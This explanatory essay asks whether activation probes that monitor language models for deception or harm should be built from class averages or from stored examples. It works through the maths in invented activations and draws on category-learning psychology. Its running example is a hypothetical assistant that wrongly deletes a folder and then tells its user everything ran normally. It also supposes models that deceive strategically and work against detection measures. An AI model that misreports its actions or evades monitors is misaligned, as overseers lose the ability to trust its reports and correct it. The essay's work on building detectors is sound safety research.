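# Should probes for deception or harm be prototypes or exemplar sets?

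## What is a probe, and what would make it a prototype or a set of exemplars?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The probe uses them to estimate whether some property holds, such as whether the text is in French or whether the model is stating something it represents as false. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation, and developers have begun to use probes to monitor live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that screens all traffic to one of its Claude models.

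To build a probe for deception, a researcher collects examples of deceptive and honest text. The researcher can then average the deceptive examples and compare each new case with that average, or keep the examples themselves and compare each new case with all of them. Psychologists call the average a prototype and the stored cases exemplars. They have argued for about fifty years over whether people learn a category such as *bird* or *chair* by forming a prototype or by storing exemplars. Most probes now in use are more or less prototypes.

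### From text to alarm

Suppose a language model is working as an office assistant, and overnight it deletes a folder it should have left alone. When its user asks in the morning how things went, the model answers, "Everything ran normally."

The model handles this answer as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model, and every layer produces an activation for it, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. A probe usually reads the activations at a single layer, which its designers have to choose. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to spot conversations that might lead to significant harm. They used cross-validation (training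 on some of the examples and testing on the rest) to choose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Kramár and colleagues also chose a layer from the middle of their model.

A linear probe, the simplest common kind, scores each token by multiplying each coordinate of its activation by a weight and adding up the products. For an activation with only three coordinates, 2, −1 and 3, and weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.4, the score would be 1 − 1 + 1.2 = 1.2. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. Training adjusts the weights until the scores separate the labelled examples as well as possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, takes high accuracy as evidence that the property can be decoded from the activations. It gives two possible explanations for low accuracy: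 the information is absent, or the probe is too simple to extract it. Even high accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

The answer has several tokens and so several scores, but the monitor needs one number. Combining the scores is called pooling. Suppose a request for malware takes up ten tokens of a 1,000-token prompt, and each of those ten scores 5 while each of the other 990 scores −1. The mean is −0.94, so averaging hides the request. Taking the maximum gives 5 and reveals it, but a long innocent text offers many chances for one stray token to score high. Some designs fall in between, such as taking the mean over a sliding window of, say, ten tokens and keeping the highest. This also gives 5 in the example, but it reduces the effect of a single stray token. An attention probe learns from the training data how much weight to give each token.

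Averaging a linear probe's token scores gives the same result as averaging the activations and scoring that average, because the score is a weighted sum of the activations. The two methods can give different scores for a detector that compares activations with stored examples, so storing whole-text averages rather than single tokens can affect its results.

Suppose the pooled score for "Everything ran normally" is 1.2. The logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns this into about 0.77. The reply sets off an alarm if the threshold is 0.7 but passes if it is 0.9. Designers decide separately what happens after an alarm. In the system that Anthropic describes, the probe sends a flagged exchange to a more powerful classifier that uses more compute, rather than blocking it. Kramár and colleagues also study a version with two thresholds, in which low scores pass,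 high scores count as attacks, and a language model examines the uncertain cases in the middle.

### How a good probe can miss most of what it is for

Lowering the threshold catches more deception but flags more innocent replies. The false positive rate is the share of innocent replies that a probe flags. To compare probes without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores above a randomly chosen innocent one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

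A probe can have a high AUROC even if it scores some honest replies above most of the deceptive ones. Suppose it scores 100 honest replies and 10 deceptive ones. Ninety-five of the honest replies score below every deceptive reply. The other five are dialogue that the model wrote for a con man in a novel, and they score above eight of the deceptive replies but below the other two. There are 10 × 100 = 1,000 ways to pair a deceptive reply with an honest one. The top two deceptive replies outscore all 100 honest replies, which gives 200 pairs, and the other eight outscore 95 each, which gives 760. The AUROC is therefore 960/1,000, or 0.96, which most people would call excellent.

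At a false positive rate of 1%, only one of the hundred honest replies can set off the alarm. The threshold then has to sit above four of the five passages of dialogue, and only two of the ten deceptive replies score above it. To catch the other eight, the operator must lower the threshold until all five passages set off the alarm, which raises the false positive rate to 5%. On a service that produces a million replies a day, that means about 50,000 false alarms a day. Even a 1% rate produces about 10,000, and if 100 of the million replies are deceptive, a probe that detects a fifth of them catches 20.

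Real probes show the same gap. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. On separate test data, it caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different data, but McKenzie and colleagues concluded that such a probe can't be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. It can still serve as a first filter. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose, while a monitor's usefulness depends on how the deceptive cases compare with the few highest-scoring innocent ones.

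### What counts as deception, and what counts as harm

A probe can only learn the distinction that its labels draw. For deception, the most important distinction is between saying what one believes is false and being mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's own belief, with the intent that the hearer accept it as true. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is inaccurate but honest. If the same model says Canberra in order to mislead, it is lying, even though the statement is true. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a man whose paranoia has convinced him of a bribe makes a call about it, and he is honest even though his call is not truthful.

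Researchers who attribute a "belief" to a model need a procedure for identifying it. Ren and colleagues treat a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. They ask about the same point three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no matters they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts that without insight into what a model assesses to be true, researchers have no workable notion of its honesty either.

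The benchmark covers only false statements, not omissions. But the office assistant could have answered "The backup finished at three," which might be true and would still conceal the folder's deletion. A usable definition of deception is therefore that a model deceives when it asserts what it represents as false, or when it intends its words, true or not, to mislead.

Intent is the harder part to establish. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators merely by its shape. A dog that whines at the door so it can play in the garden may only have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs in order to change what the other player thinks. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably belongs with the dog, and a model playing a lying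 character in a story may have no intention of fooling anybody. Smith and colleagues want detectors for deception like the poker player's. *AI Deception* (2025) doesn't require intent. It counts a signal as deceptive if it reliably produces a belief at odds with the signaller's own, the receiver acts on that belief, and the signaller stands to gain. This definition is easier to apply from outside the model. But a probe can only distinguish lying from error if the two differ in the model's activations, so a deception probe has nothing to detect when a model makes something up while representing it as true.

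Harm is complicated for a different reason, which is that a request can be harmful when the answer is not, and vice versa. A model may refuse to explain how to build a bomb, or it may answer an innocent question about sleeping pills with a dangerous dose. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of safety classifiers from the Qwen team, defines harmful requests and harmful answers separately. A harmful request raises a dangerous topic or tries to elicit an unsafe response, and a harmful answer gives harmful information or advice. The classifiers also record whether an answer was a refusal. Eight categories apply to both requests and answers, including violence, self-harm, exposure of personal data and copyright violation. A ninth, for attempts to override the model's instructions, applies only to requests. A middle label, "controversial", covers cases whose harmfulness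 depends on context. Kramár and colleagues monitor only requests, so their probes detect something different from probes trained on answers, although people call both harm probes.

### Average birds and remembered birds

A penguin has feathers and lays eggs, but it cannot fly, and it swims like a seal. Someone seeing one for the first time might work out that it is a bird by asking whether it is closer to their idea of the average bird, something small that flies and perches, than to the average fish or mammal. Or they might remember particular birds, such as a duck and an ostrich, and ask how strongly the penguin resembles them.

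A prototype is a single summary of a category, such as the average bird. *RUBubbles as a novel tool to study categorization learning*, a paper on the psychology of categories, describes a prototype as the category's most typical example or central tendency. The paper contrasts this with an exemplar strategy, in which the learner compares a new item with the stored members of both categories. For example, someone who uses exemplars to tell birds from bats remembers members of both groups, and a remembered bat counts against calling the next bat a bird.

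A compromise between keeping one average and remembering every example is to keep several averages. A person might group birds into songbirds, seabirds and large flightless birds, keep an average for each group, and call something a bird if it fits any of them. Statisticians call this a mixture model, and it has more than one cluster but fewer clusters than examples. The groups in this case are subtypes, which are recognisable kinds within the category. The clusters an algorithm finds may not match the subtypes, because it may sort birds by size, or lies by the topic of the conversation.

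Psychologists also use the term typicality for how good an example of its category something is. *Premise typicality as feature inference decision-making in perceptual categories* gives an explanation, which goes back to Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis, that a typical member shares many features with other members and few with the members of other categories. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin because it flies, as most birds do.

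All of this also applies to activations. A nearest-mean probe stores one average activation for deceptive text and one for honest text, and assigns each new case to whichever average is closer. An ordinary linear probe is often closely related to this. An exemplar detector stores the labelled activations and adds up how similar the new case is to each. A mixture detector might form separate clusters for invented facts, feigned ignorance and concealment, if the activations divide that way.

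### The odd member and the innocent lookalike

"Atypical" can mean two things, which lead to opposite errors. A penguin is a bird, but it is far from the average bird. A similar case among lies might be a true sentence chosen to mislead, and a probe that misses it produces a false negative. A bat only resembles a bird, and flagging this kind of lookalike is a false positive. People who build monitors call these lookalikes hard negatives. Kramár and colleagues had security experts collect some, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax exploited a flaw in the software Apache Struts. The Qwen team built pairs with the same surface form, like "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the verb alone would not determine the verdict.

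Kramár and colleagues also weight the errors differently when they choose a threshold. They give a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a hard negative 2. They are therefore much more willing to occasionally flag a student of computer security than someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. Different weights would move the threshold and might favor a different design.

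Both kinds of atypical case matter more once a probe is used outside the laboratory, because the cases there differ from those it was trained on. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) points out that probes can degrade under this distribution shift even when the underlying model stays fixed. The shift can be in the form of the input, as when a probe trained on short prompts is applied to prompts of several hundred thousand tokens, or in the kind of deception. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests the second kind of shift directly by training probes on lies that a model told because its instructions called for deception, then scoring them on other types of lies. In one type, the model denies knowing the answer to a question after the user has announced a harmful purpose. In another, it contradicts its own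 established description of itself.

Tests like that imitate the situation in which a monitor would be most useful. If developers can foresee and measure a form of bad behaviour, they have other remedies. Smith and colleagues give the example of flattery, which is visible in a model's behaviour and can probably be reduced with ordinary training. A model that deceives strategically and has some grasp of its own situation might work against such measures, and nobody has a good stock of confirmed examples of such deception to train a probe on. So the deception or harm that most needs catching is likely to be a kind the builders did not think of first, and it will be missing from both the average and the stored examples.

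How a probe handles a new kind of lie depends on what that lie has in common with the known ones. Smith and colleagues describe an easy world in which some internal feature is active whenever a model deceives. In that world, averaging many lies should cancel out their topics and wording and leave the common feature, so a probe built from the average would still detect a new kind of lie. They also describe a harder world in which each kind of deception has its own mechanism, which they expect by default for the simpler, reflex-like forms. An average over such kinds may not closely resemble any of them. Stored examples would preserve each known kind, but they would flag a new lie only if it were close to one of the old ones.

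## When is a linear probe the same thing as a prototype?

A linear probe is a prototype if its direction runs from one class average to the other and its threshold is halfway between them. Most trained probes differ from this in some way, and the differences largely determine which unusual lies they catch. These differences are easy to calculate in an invented example with two coordinates instead of several thousand.

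In this example, ten honest replies all have the activation (0, 0). Eight lies of a common kind, such as invented facts, are at (4, 0), and two lies of a rarer kind, perhaps concealments, are at (−2, 4). Real activations vary within each group, but using identical ones keeps the arithmetic short.

### The nearest-mean rule

Let m1 be the average lie and m0 the average honest reply, which here is (0, 0). The first coordinate of m1 is (8 × 4 − 2 × 2)/10 = 2.8 and the second is (2 × 4)/10 = 0.8, so m1 is (2.8, 0.8), where there are no actual lies.

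A nearest-mean probe flags a new activation x if x is closer to m1 than to m0. Subtracting one squared distance from the other gives

|x − m0|² − |x − m1|² = 2(m1 − m0)·x − (|m1|² − |m0|²).

The dot stands for the weighted sum that a linear probe computes. Each squared distance contains the term |x|², and the subtraction removes it, so nothing curved remains. Halving the result gives the score

(m1 − m0)·(x − (m1 + m0)/2),

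which is positive for a lie. This is a linear probe with the weights m1 − m0 and its threshold at the midpoint of the two averages. Schölkopf (2000), in *Statistical Learning and Kernel Methods*, derives the same rule as his first example of a learning algorithm.

In the example, the weights are 2.8 and 0.8, and the midpoint's weighted sum is 4.24. A common lie scores 11.2 − 4.24 = 6.96, and an honest reply scores −4.24. A rare lie scores −5.6 + 3.2 − 4.24 = −6.64, so the probe misses it. Because the rare lies score below the honest replies, any threshold low enough to catch them also flags all ten honest replies. The AUROC is 0.8.

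Researchers choose the threshold separately from the direction, and they don't always put it at the midpoint. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses the difference of the two averages as its direction but classifies a sentence by whether the weighted sum is above zero. That matches the nearest-mean rule only if the two averages are equally far from the origin. If every coordinate in the example were 10 higher, an honest reply would have a weighted sum of 36, and a threshold of zero would flag all twenty replies. Subtracting the midpoint from every activation beforehand makes the two rules match.

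### Measuring distance differently

Ordinary distance counts a one-unit gap the same in every direction. But if lies vary widely in some direction because they differ in topic or length, a gap from the average lie in that direction is weak evidence that a statement is not a lie. Mahalanobis distance gives such gaps less weight. It uses a covariance matrix S, which records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together. The squared distance from x to an average m is (x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m), where S⁻¹ is the inverse of S.

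If both classes share the same covariance S, the quadratic term in x cancels as before. The direction becomes S⁻¹(m1 − m0), and the threshold stays at the midpoint. Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis. It is still a prototype method, because it amounts to stretching the space until each class forms a round cloud and then picking the nearer average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that if the clouds are already round, the direction is the difference of the averages. If each class has its own covariance, the quadratic terms don't cancel and the boundary is generally curved.

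You often can't tell from a probe's name which version it is. For example, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "mean-difference" probe whose algorithm also returns the inverse covariance of the two classes.

With several thousand coordinates and fewer examples, S has no inverse. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) makes it invertible by adding a constant λ to every diagonal entry. When λ is very large, the covariance has almost no effect, and the probe's direction is the plain difference of averages. As λ approaches zero, the probe comes to use only the part of that difference that is perpendicular to the directions in which members of the same class differ.

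In the example, members of the same class differ only along the line from the common lies to the rare ones. Removing that direction from m1 − m0 leaves the direction (1, 1.5). If x and y now stand for the two coordinates, the weighted sum x + 1.5y is 4 for both kinds of lie and 0 for honest replies, so the boundary is x + 1.5y = 2. This probe catches every lie, although it too stores only averages and a covariance matrix.

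If λ equals the average variance per coordinate, the direction is about (1, 0.85). The rare lies then have a weighted sum of 1.4, which is above the honest replies at 0 but below the midpoint at 1.7. The AUROC is therefore 1, but the midpoint threshold still misses the rare lies.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this family of probes on three models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probes had to separate true from false answers to questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and positive from negative Yelp reviews. On examples held back from training, the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 when λ was near the average variance, but 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of averages. When activations vary much more in some directions than in others, a prototype with ordinary distance can therefore be a poor detector even though a good linear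 one exists.

Their test data came from the same two datasets as their training data, which favors the covariance correction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recommend the correction only for new data that resemble the training data, because S describes how the training examples happened to vary. For other data they propose the plain difference, which generalised about as well as more elaborate methods in their tests.

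The difference of averages also often works better than the best detecting direction for steering a model, which means adding a direction to its activations. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the direction with λ at the average variance shifted the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of averages did. In principle, m1 − m0 describes how the classes differ, and multiplying it by S⁻¹ gives a direction for telling them apart despite everything else that varies.

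### Which examples set the weights

Most researchers train linear probes by logistic regression. The probe computes a probability p by applying the logistic function to a weighted sum plus a constant, and training adjusts the weights to make the labels as probable as possible. A penalty on large weights usually keeps them from growing without limit. With a penalty of strength k on half the squared length of the weight vector w, setting the derivative to zero gives

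w = (1/k) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest reply, and the sum runs over the training examples.

The nearest-mean direction is also a weighted sum of training examples, but it weights every lie by 1/n1 and every honest reply by −1/n0, where n1 and n0 are the numbers of lies and honest replies. Logistic regression weights each example by its remaining error. A lie to which the probe assigns a 0.99 probability of being a lie has a weight of 0.01, and one at 0.6 has a weight of 0.4. Blatant lies therefore have very little influence on the direction, which depends much more on lies the probe is unsure about and honest replies that resemble lies.

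How far the probe departs from a prototype depends on the penalty on its weights. A very strong penalty keeps the weights near zero, so the probe gives every example nearly the same probability. All the lies then have nearly equal errors, as do all the honest replies, and the direction is the difference between the two classes' averages. As the penalty shrinks to zero, if a line can separate the classes, the direction tends towards the maximum-margin one, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. In Schölkopf's geometric description, the boundary cuts in half, at a right angle, the shortest line between the smallest convex shapes that enclose each class. Only the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, affect the result, and they need not be typical of their class.

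In the running example, the shape around the honest replies is a point, and the shape around the lies is the segment from (4, 0) to (−2, 4). The perpendicular bisector of the shortest line between them is again x + 1.5y = 2. The covariance method and the maximum margin agree here because the example is so small, but in general they differ. If the data also included eight especially blatant lies at (10, 0), the average lie would move to (6, 0.44), even further from the rare lies, but the maximum-margin line would not move.

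Logistic regression is linear but is not a prototype, although the two can coincide. Sadeghi and Becker note that logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis have the same ideal direction if both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds with the same covariance.

Marks and Tegmark see a drawback in logistic regression's dependence on borderline cases. They imagine a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't at right angles to it. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from the other feature. The tilt helps on data like the training set, but the resulting direction is no longer the one that represents truth. The difference of averages does identify the truth direction here, because the unrelated feature varies independently of truth and averages out.

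### Keeping every example

The best-known exemplar model in psychology is the generalized context model, or GCM, which Robert Nosofsky introduced in 1986. Ashby and Rosedahl (2017), in *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory*, give its equations. The model first computes the distance from the new case x to each stored example xᵢ:

d(x, xᵢ) = (Σⱼ aⱼ |xⱼ − xᵢⱼ|ʳ)^(1/r).

The sum runs over the coordinates. With r = 2 and equal weights, this is proportional to ordinary distance. With r = 1, it adds up the gaps in each coordinate, as in city-block distance. The numbers aⱼ are attention weights, which are unrelated to a language model's attention layers. The larger aⱼ is, the more a difference in coordinate j counts. If r = 2 and each aⱼ is one over the variance of its coordinate, the result is Mahalanobis distance without the correlations between coordinates.

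The model then turns distance into similarity:

s(x, xᵢ) = exp(−c·d(x, xᵢ)).

An identical example has a similarity of 1, and c controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With c = 1, an example one unit away has a similarity of 0.37, and one five units away has a similarity of 0.007. Some versions square the distance inside the exponential.

Finally, the model adds up the similarities to the stored lies, S1, and to the stored honest replies, S0, and applies a choice rule:

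P(lie) = b1·S1^γ / (b1·S1^γ + b0·S0^γ).

The constants b1 and b0 represent a bias towards one answer, and γ is the response-scaling parameter. When the biases are equal and γ = 1, the probability is the similarity to the lies divided by the total similarity.

For a new case at (−2, 4), with c = 1 and ordinary distance, the two stored rare lies each add a similarity of 1. The eight common lies are 7.2 units away and together add only 0.006. The ten honest replies are 4.5 units away and together add 0.114. The probability of a lie is 2.006/2.120, or about 0.95, so the exemplar model catches the rare lies that the nearest-mean probe ranked below every honest reply.

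Raising γ to 2 would lift the probability above 0.99. Navarro's *On the Interaction Between Exemplar-Based Concepts and a Response Scaling Process* discusses three interpretations of γ: as a property of the decision, of the similarity to a category, or of the underlying representation. Psychologists need γ because people's answers can be more or less decisive than the similarities alone predict. It matters less for a probe. If the biases are equal, γ changes how far the probabilities are from 0.5 but not which side they fall on. It also doesn't change the ranking of cases, so the AUROC stays the same.

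### How stored examples turn back into averages

The exemplar model owes its success with the rare lies to its curved similarity function. Storing the examples isn't enough. If similarity were the dot product x·xᵢ, the average similarity to the n1 lies would be

(1/n1) Σ x·xᵢ = x·((1/n1) Σ xᵢ) = x·m1.

Suppose a detector scores a new activation x by its average dot product with the stored lies minus its average dot product with the stored honest replies. The score equals (m1 − m0)·x, where m1 and m0 are the means of the lies and the honest replies, and m1 − m0 is the nearest-mean direction. A detector that stores a million labelled activations therefore gives the same ranking as a probe that stores only this one vector. If the detector sums the dot products instead of averaging them, the larger class also gets more weight.

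Schölkopf extends this argument to curved similarities. Many of them, including exp(−c·d) with ordinary distance, equal a dot product in a higher-dimensional space, often one with infinitely many dimensions. Comparing an item's average similarity to each class is the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean in that space, apart from a shift in the threshold. So we can also describe an exemplar model with classes of equal size as a prototype model, but its prototypes usually don't correspond to any point in the original space.

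The value of c determines how much detail from the stored examples the model uses. As c grows, the nearest stored example dominates the sums, because an example farther away by g has a similarity exp(−c·g) times as large, and this factor shrinks towards zero. The model becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns the label of the closest example. With c = 0.1, similarity fades so slowly that the eight common lies and ten honest replies have a large influence even at (−2, 4). The probability there falls to 0.48, and the model misses the rare lies even though it has stored both.

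If similarity uses squared distance, an exemplar model with a very small c reduces to a prototype model. The average squared distance from x to the members of a class equals the squared distance from x to their mean plus a constant for their spread. When the classes are the same size, the boundary is therefore parallel to the nearest-mean boundary, but shifted according to the difference in spread.

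### Between one summary and all the examples

A mixture model sums similarity over cluster centres instead of individual examples. *Unifying Rational Models of Categorization via the Hierarchical Dirichlet Process* (Griffiths, Canini and colleagues, 2007) describes a range of these models, from prototype models, which have one cluster per category and so one term in the sum, to exemplar models, which have one cluster per example. Wills, in *Models of Categorization*, also treats prototypes and exemplars as special cases of clusters.

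In the running example, the lies within each kind coincide, so two clusters of lies weighted by size give exactly the same answers as the ten stored lies. With real data, a cluster averages its members, which removes individual differences but may merge kinds that should stay separate.

Researchers can set the number of clusters themselves or infer it from the data. Griffiths and colleagues describe one method for inferring it, which goes through the examples one at a time. For each example, the method first gives every existing cluster a probability proportional to its size and reserves some probability for a new cluster. If eight lies are in one cluster and two in another, and the parameter that controls new clusters is 1, the next lie has starting probabilities of 8/11 and 2/11 for the existing clusters and 1/11 for a new one. The method then multiplies each probability by how well the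 lie fits that cluster. A lie unlike any earlier one can still start its own cluster because it fits the existing ones poorly.

### Similarity as density

Ashby and Alfonso-Reese (1995), in *Categorization as probability density estimation*, gave these models a common statistical interpretation. If the densities of lies and honest replies were known at every point, an optimal classifier would compare the two, after adjusting for how common lies are. In practice, a classifier has to estimate the densities from examples, and the models differ in how they estimate them.

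A prototype model assumes a shape for the density, such as a Gaussian cloud, and estimates its centre. An exemplar model assumes no shape. It places a small hump on every stored example and adds up the humps, which statisticians call kernel density estimation. If each class is a Gaussian cloud and the two share a covariance, the direction S⁻¹(m1 − m0) gives the highest AUROC that any score can achieve, so storing the examples cannot improve it. But the lies in the running example form two separate clumps, and a single round cloud centred on (2.8, 0.8) describes them badly because it is densest where no lie occurs.

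However, as Griffiths and colleagues point out, a method that can fit any shape needs more data to find the right one. Two rare lies are little evidence of the shape of a whole region. In an activation space of thousands of dimensions, humps around a few hundred examples leave almost all of the space empty.

A second interpretation connects exemplar models with logistic regression. With γ = 1 and equal biases, the GCM's probability is the logistic function of log S1 − log S0. If we replace this difference with a weighted sum of similarities and learn a weight for each stored example, we get kernel logistic regression. ALCOVE, John Kruschke's 1992 neural-network version of the GCM, has the same form for two categories. The learned weights let the model give more influence to the examples that matter most, as ordinary logistic regression does.

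Learned weights also make it easy to memorise noise. If two stored examples have a similarity of 0.99 and opposite labels, the model can fit targets of 1 and −1 exactly with weights of 100 and −100. With those weights, the model no longer follows the principle that similar cases should have similar labels. A penalty on large weights prevents this, so an exemplar model with learned weights needs one, just as a linear probe does.

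### A new kind of lie and a wrong label

The nearest-mean probe, the better line x + 1.5y = 2 and the exemplar model all miss a new kind of lie at (−4, −4). The nearest-mean score there is −18.64, and the point is on the honest side of the line. The exemplar model gives a probability of about 0.04 that the reply is a lie. Every stored example is far away, but the honest replies are the closest, and the model's choice rule depends only on the ratio of the summed similarities to the two classes.

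Kernel logistic regression with all its weights fixed at 1 for lies and −1 for honest replies would give 0.49 instead. Both sums are close to zero, so their difference is too, and the logistic function of zero is 0.5. This model gives the unfamiliar case nearly even odds, while the other classifies it as honest with high confidence. A monitor's operator could send a case with nearly even odds to a more expensive check, so this small difference in the formula might matter more than whether the detector stores examples.

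Once someone has labelled a lie at (−4, −4), the exemplar model only has to store it, and the probability for another lie at that point rises to 0.97. No linear probe can adapt in the same way. The honest replies at (0, 0) lie inside the triangle formed by the three kinds of lie. Specifically,

(0, 0) = 3/7 × (4, 0) + 2/7 × (−2, 4) + 2/7 × (−4, −4).

A linear probe's score at (0, 0) must therefore be the same weighted average of its scores for the three kinds of lie. If all three scores are above the threshold, so is the score for the honest replies. The two classes are no longer linearly separable, which means that no line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, has all the lies on one side and all the honest replies on the other. Psychologists have tested whether people, too, find such categories harder to learn.

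The flexibility of exemplar models makes them more sensitive to wrong labels. We return to the original twenty replies and add an honest reply at (0, −3) that an annotator has labelled a lie. For a new honest reply at the same point, the exemplar model's probability of a lie rises from 0.10 to 0.68, which is a false alarm. The nearest-mean score there rises from −6.64 to −4.71, and the probe still classifies the reply as honest. The wrong label affects this probe less because the mislabelled reply is only one of the eleven averaged to get the mean for lies.

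| Case | Nearest-mean score (above 0 is a lie) | Score for the line: x + 1.5y − 2 (above 0 is a lie) | Exemplar probability, c = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest reply at (0, 0) | −4.24 | −2 | 0.02 |
| Common lie at (4, 0) | 6.96 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Rare lie at (−2, 4) | −6.64 | 2 | 0.95 |
| New kind of lie at (−4, −4), before any is stored | −18.64 | −12 | 0.04 |
| Honest reply at (0, −3), after the wrong label | −4.71 | −6.5 | 0.68 |

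The line in the table stays fixed after the labelling mistake. Retraining by logistic regression without a penalty gives similar results. The retrained probe scores the rare lies at 0.63 and the mislabelled reply at 0.01, because no straight boundary can include that reply among the lies without also including the honest replies at (0, 0) or excluding other lies.

A mixture can also do well here. An algorithm that fits two clusters to the eleven examples labelled as lies, minimising squared distances to the cluster centres, groups the mislabelled example with the eight common lies. With clusters weighted by size, the probability at (0, −3) is then only 0.18, while the rare lies stay at 0.95. With a third cluster, the mislabelled example would get its own cluster and the false alarm would return. The algorithm can't distinguish a single wrong label from a single example of a new kind of lie,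 so any setting that protects against wrong labels makes new kinds of lie harder to learn.

### Why enclosure is rarer in thousands of dimensions

Surrounding a point in D dimensions takes at least D + 1 kinds of lie, so it takes at least three in a plane and four in three-dimensional space. If a model's activations have 4,096 coordinates and the kinds of lie vary freely in all those dimensions, there must be at least 4,097 kinds before the honest average can be inside the shape they form.

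The odds can be calculated under a simple assumption. Let each kind of lie lie in a random direction from the honest replies, with opposite directions equally likely. With k kinds in D dimensions, the chance that the honest replies are not surrounded is

[C(k−1, 0) + C(k−1, 1) + … + C(k−1, D−1)] / 2^(k−1),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. Three kinds in a plane give (1 + 2)/4, so they surround the honest replies a quarter of the time. Ten kinds of lie do so 91% of the time in three dimensions, half the time in five, and never in ten or more. Real kinds of lie aren't scattered at random, but the calculation shows how quickly extra dimensions make room for a separating boundary.

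However, the number of coordinates is the wrong value for D. If every reply in the example had another 4,000 coordinates, all equal to zero, the honest replies would still be inside the triangle. If those coordinates held a little random noise instead, a linear probe could separate the training data perfectly, because a few dozen noisy points in thousands of dimensions are separable under almost any labelling. But the probe would be fitting the noise, so it would not separate new replies, whose noise would be different. Perfect accuracy on a training set with fewer examples than coordinates is therefore no evidence that the classes are linearly separable.

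The relevant quantity is the effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary substantially. One common measure is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. With a variance of 10 in two directions and 0.001 in 4,000 others, the result is 24²/200, or about 2.9. Ten kinds of lie could easily surround the honest replies in such data, even with 4,002 coordinates.

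Even this number can be misleading, because a direction with little variance may still separate the classes reliably. If every lie were shifted by 0.2 along one of the low-variance directions, where the typical variation is 0.03, that direction alone would separate lies from honest replies almost perfectly. The plain difference of averages would give it a weight of 0.2, compared with 2.8 for the first coordinate of the original example, but the covariance correction would enormously increase its relative weight. Smith and colleagues describe this easy case, in which all deception shares one feature. A linear probe could then catch even the lie at (−4, −4) before anyone had labelled it.

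## What did the classic experiments on human category learning find?

The early evidence seemed to favor prototypes. For *On the genesis of abstract ideas* (1968), Michael Posner and Steven Keele made random patterns of nine dots as prototypes, then shifted the dots to produce several distortions of each. People learned, with feedback, to sort the distortions into categories, but never saw the prototypes during training. They then sorted a mix of practised patterns, new distortions and the prototypes. In *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978), Medin and Schaffer reviewed this and similar studies and reported that people classified the unseen prototypes almost as quickly and accurately as the practised patterns, and better than other new patterns.

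In 1970 Posner and Keele added a one-week delay, after which performance had dropped more on the practised patterns than on the prototypes. The usual explanation was that people store both an average and the individual patterns, and forget the individual patterns sooner.

### How stored examples can mimic a prototype

A model that stores only examples predicts both results. Suppose every item has nine features with values of 0 or 1, and the prototype of category A is nine 1s. Each of the four practised items in category A has a different pair of features set to 0. Category B has the same prototype and practised items, but with the 0s and 1s swapped.

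Medin and Schaffer's context model, which Nosofsky later generalized into the GCM, computes the similarity of two items by multiplying one value for each feature on which they differ. If each value is 0.5, items that differ on two features have a similarity of 0.25, and items that differ on four have 0.0625. The probability that the model assigns an item to a category is that category's share of the item's summed similarity to all stored examples.

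A practised item from A matches its own stored copy exactly but differs from each of the other three A items on four features. The unseen prototype has no stored copy, but it differs from each of the four A items on only two features. It is also further from category B, because it differs from every B item on seven features, while the practised item differs from three of them on only five. The model's probability of classifying an item correctly is 0.97 for the prototype, 0.93 for the practised item, and 0.89 for a new item that changes one feature from each of two pairs.

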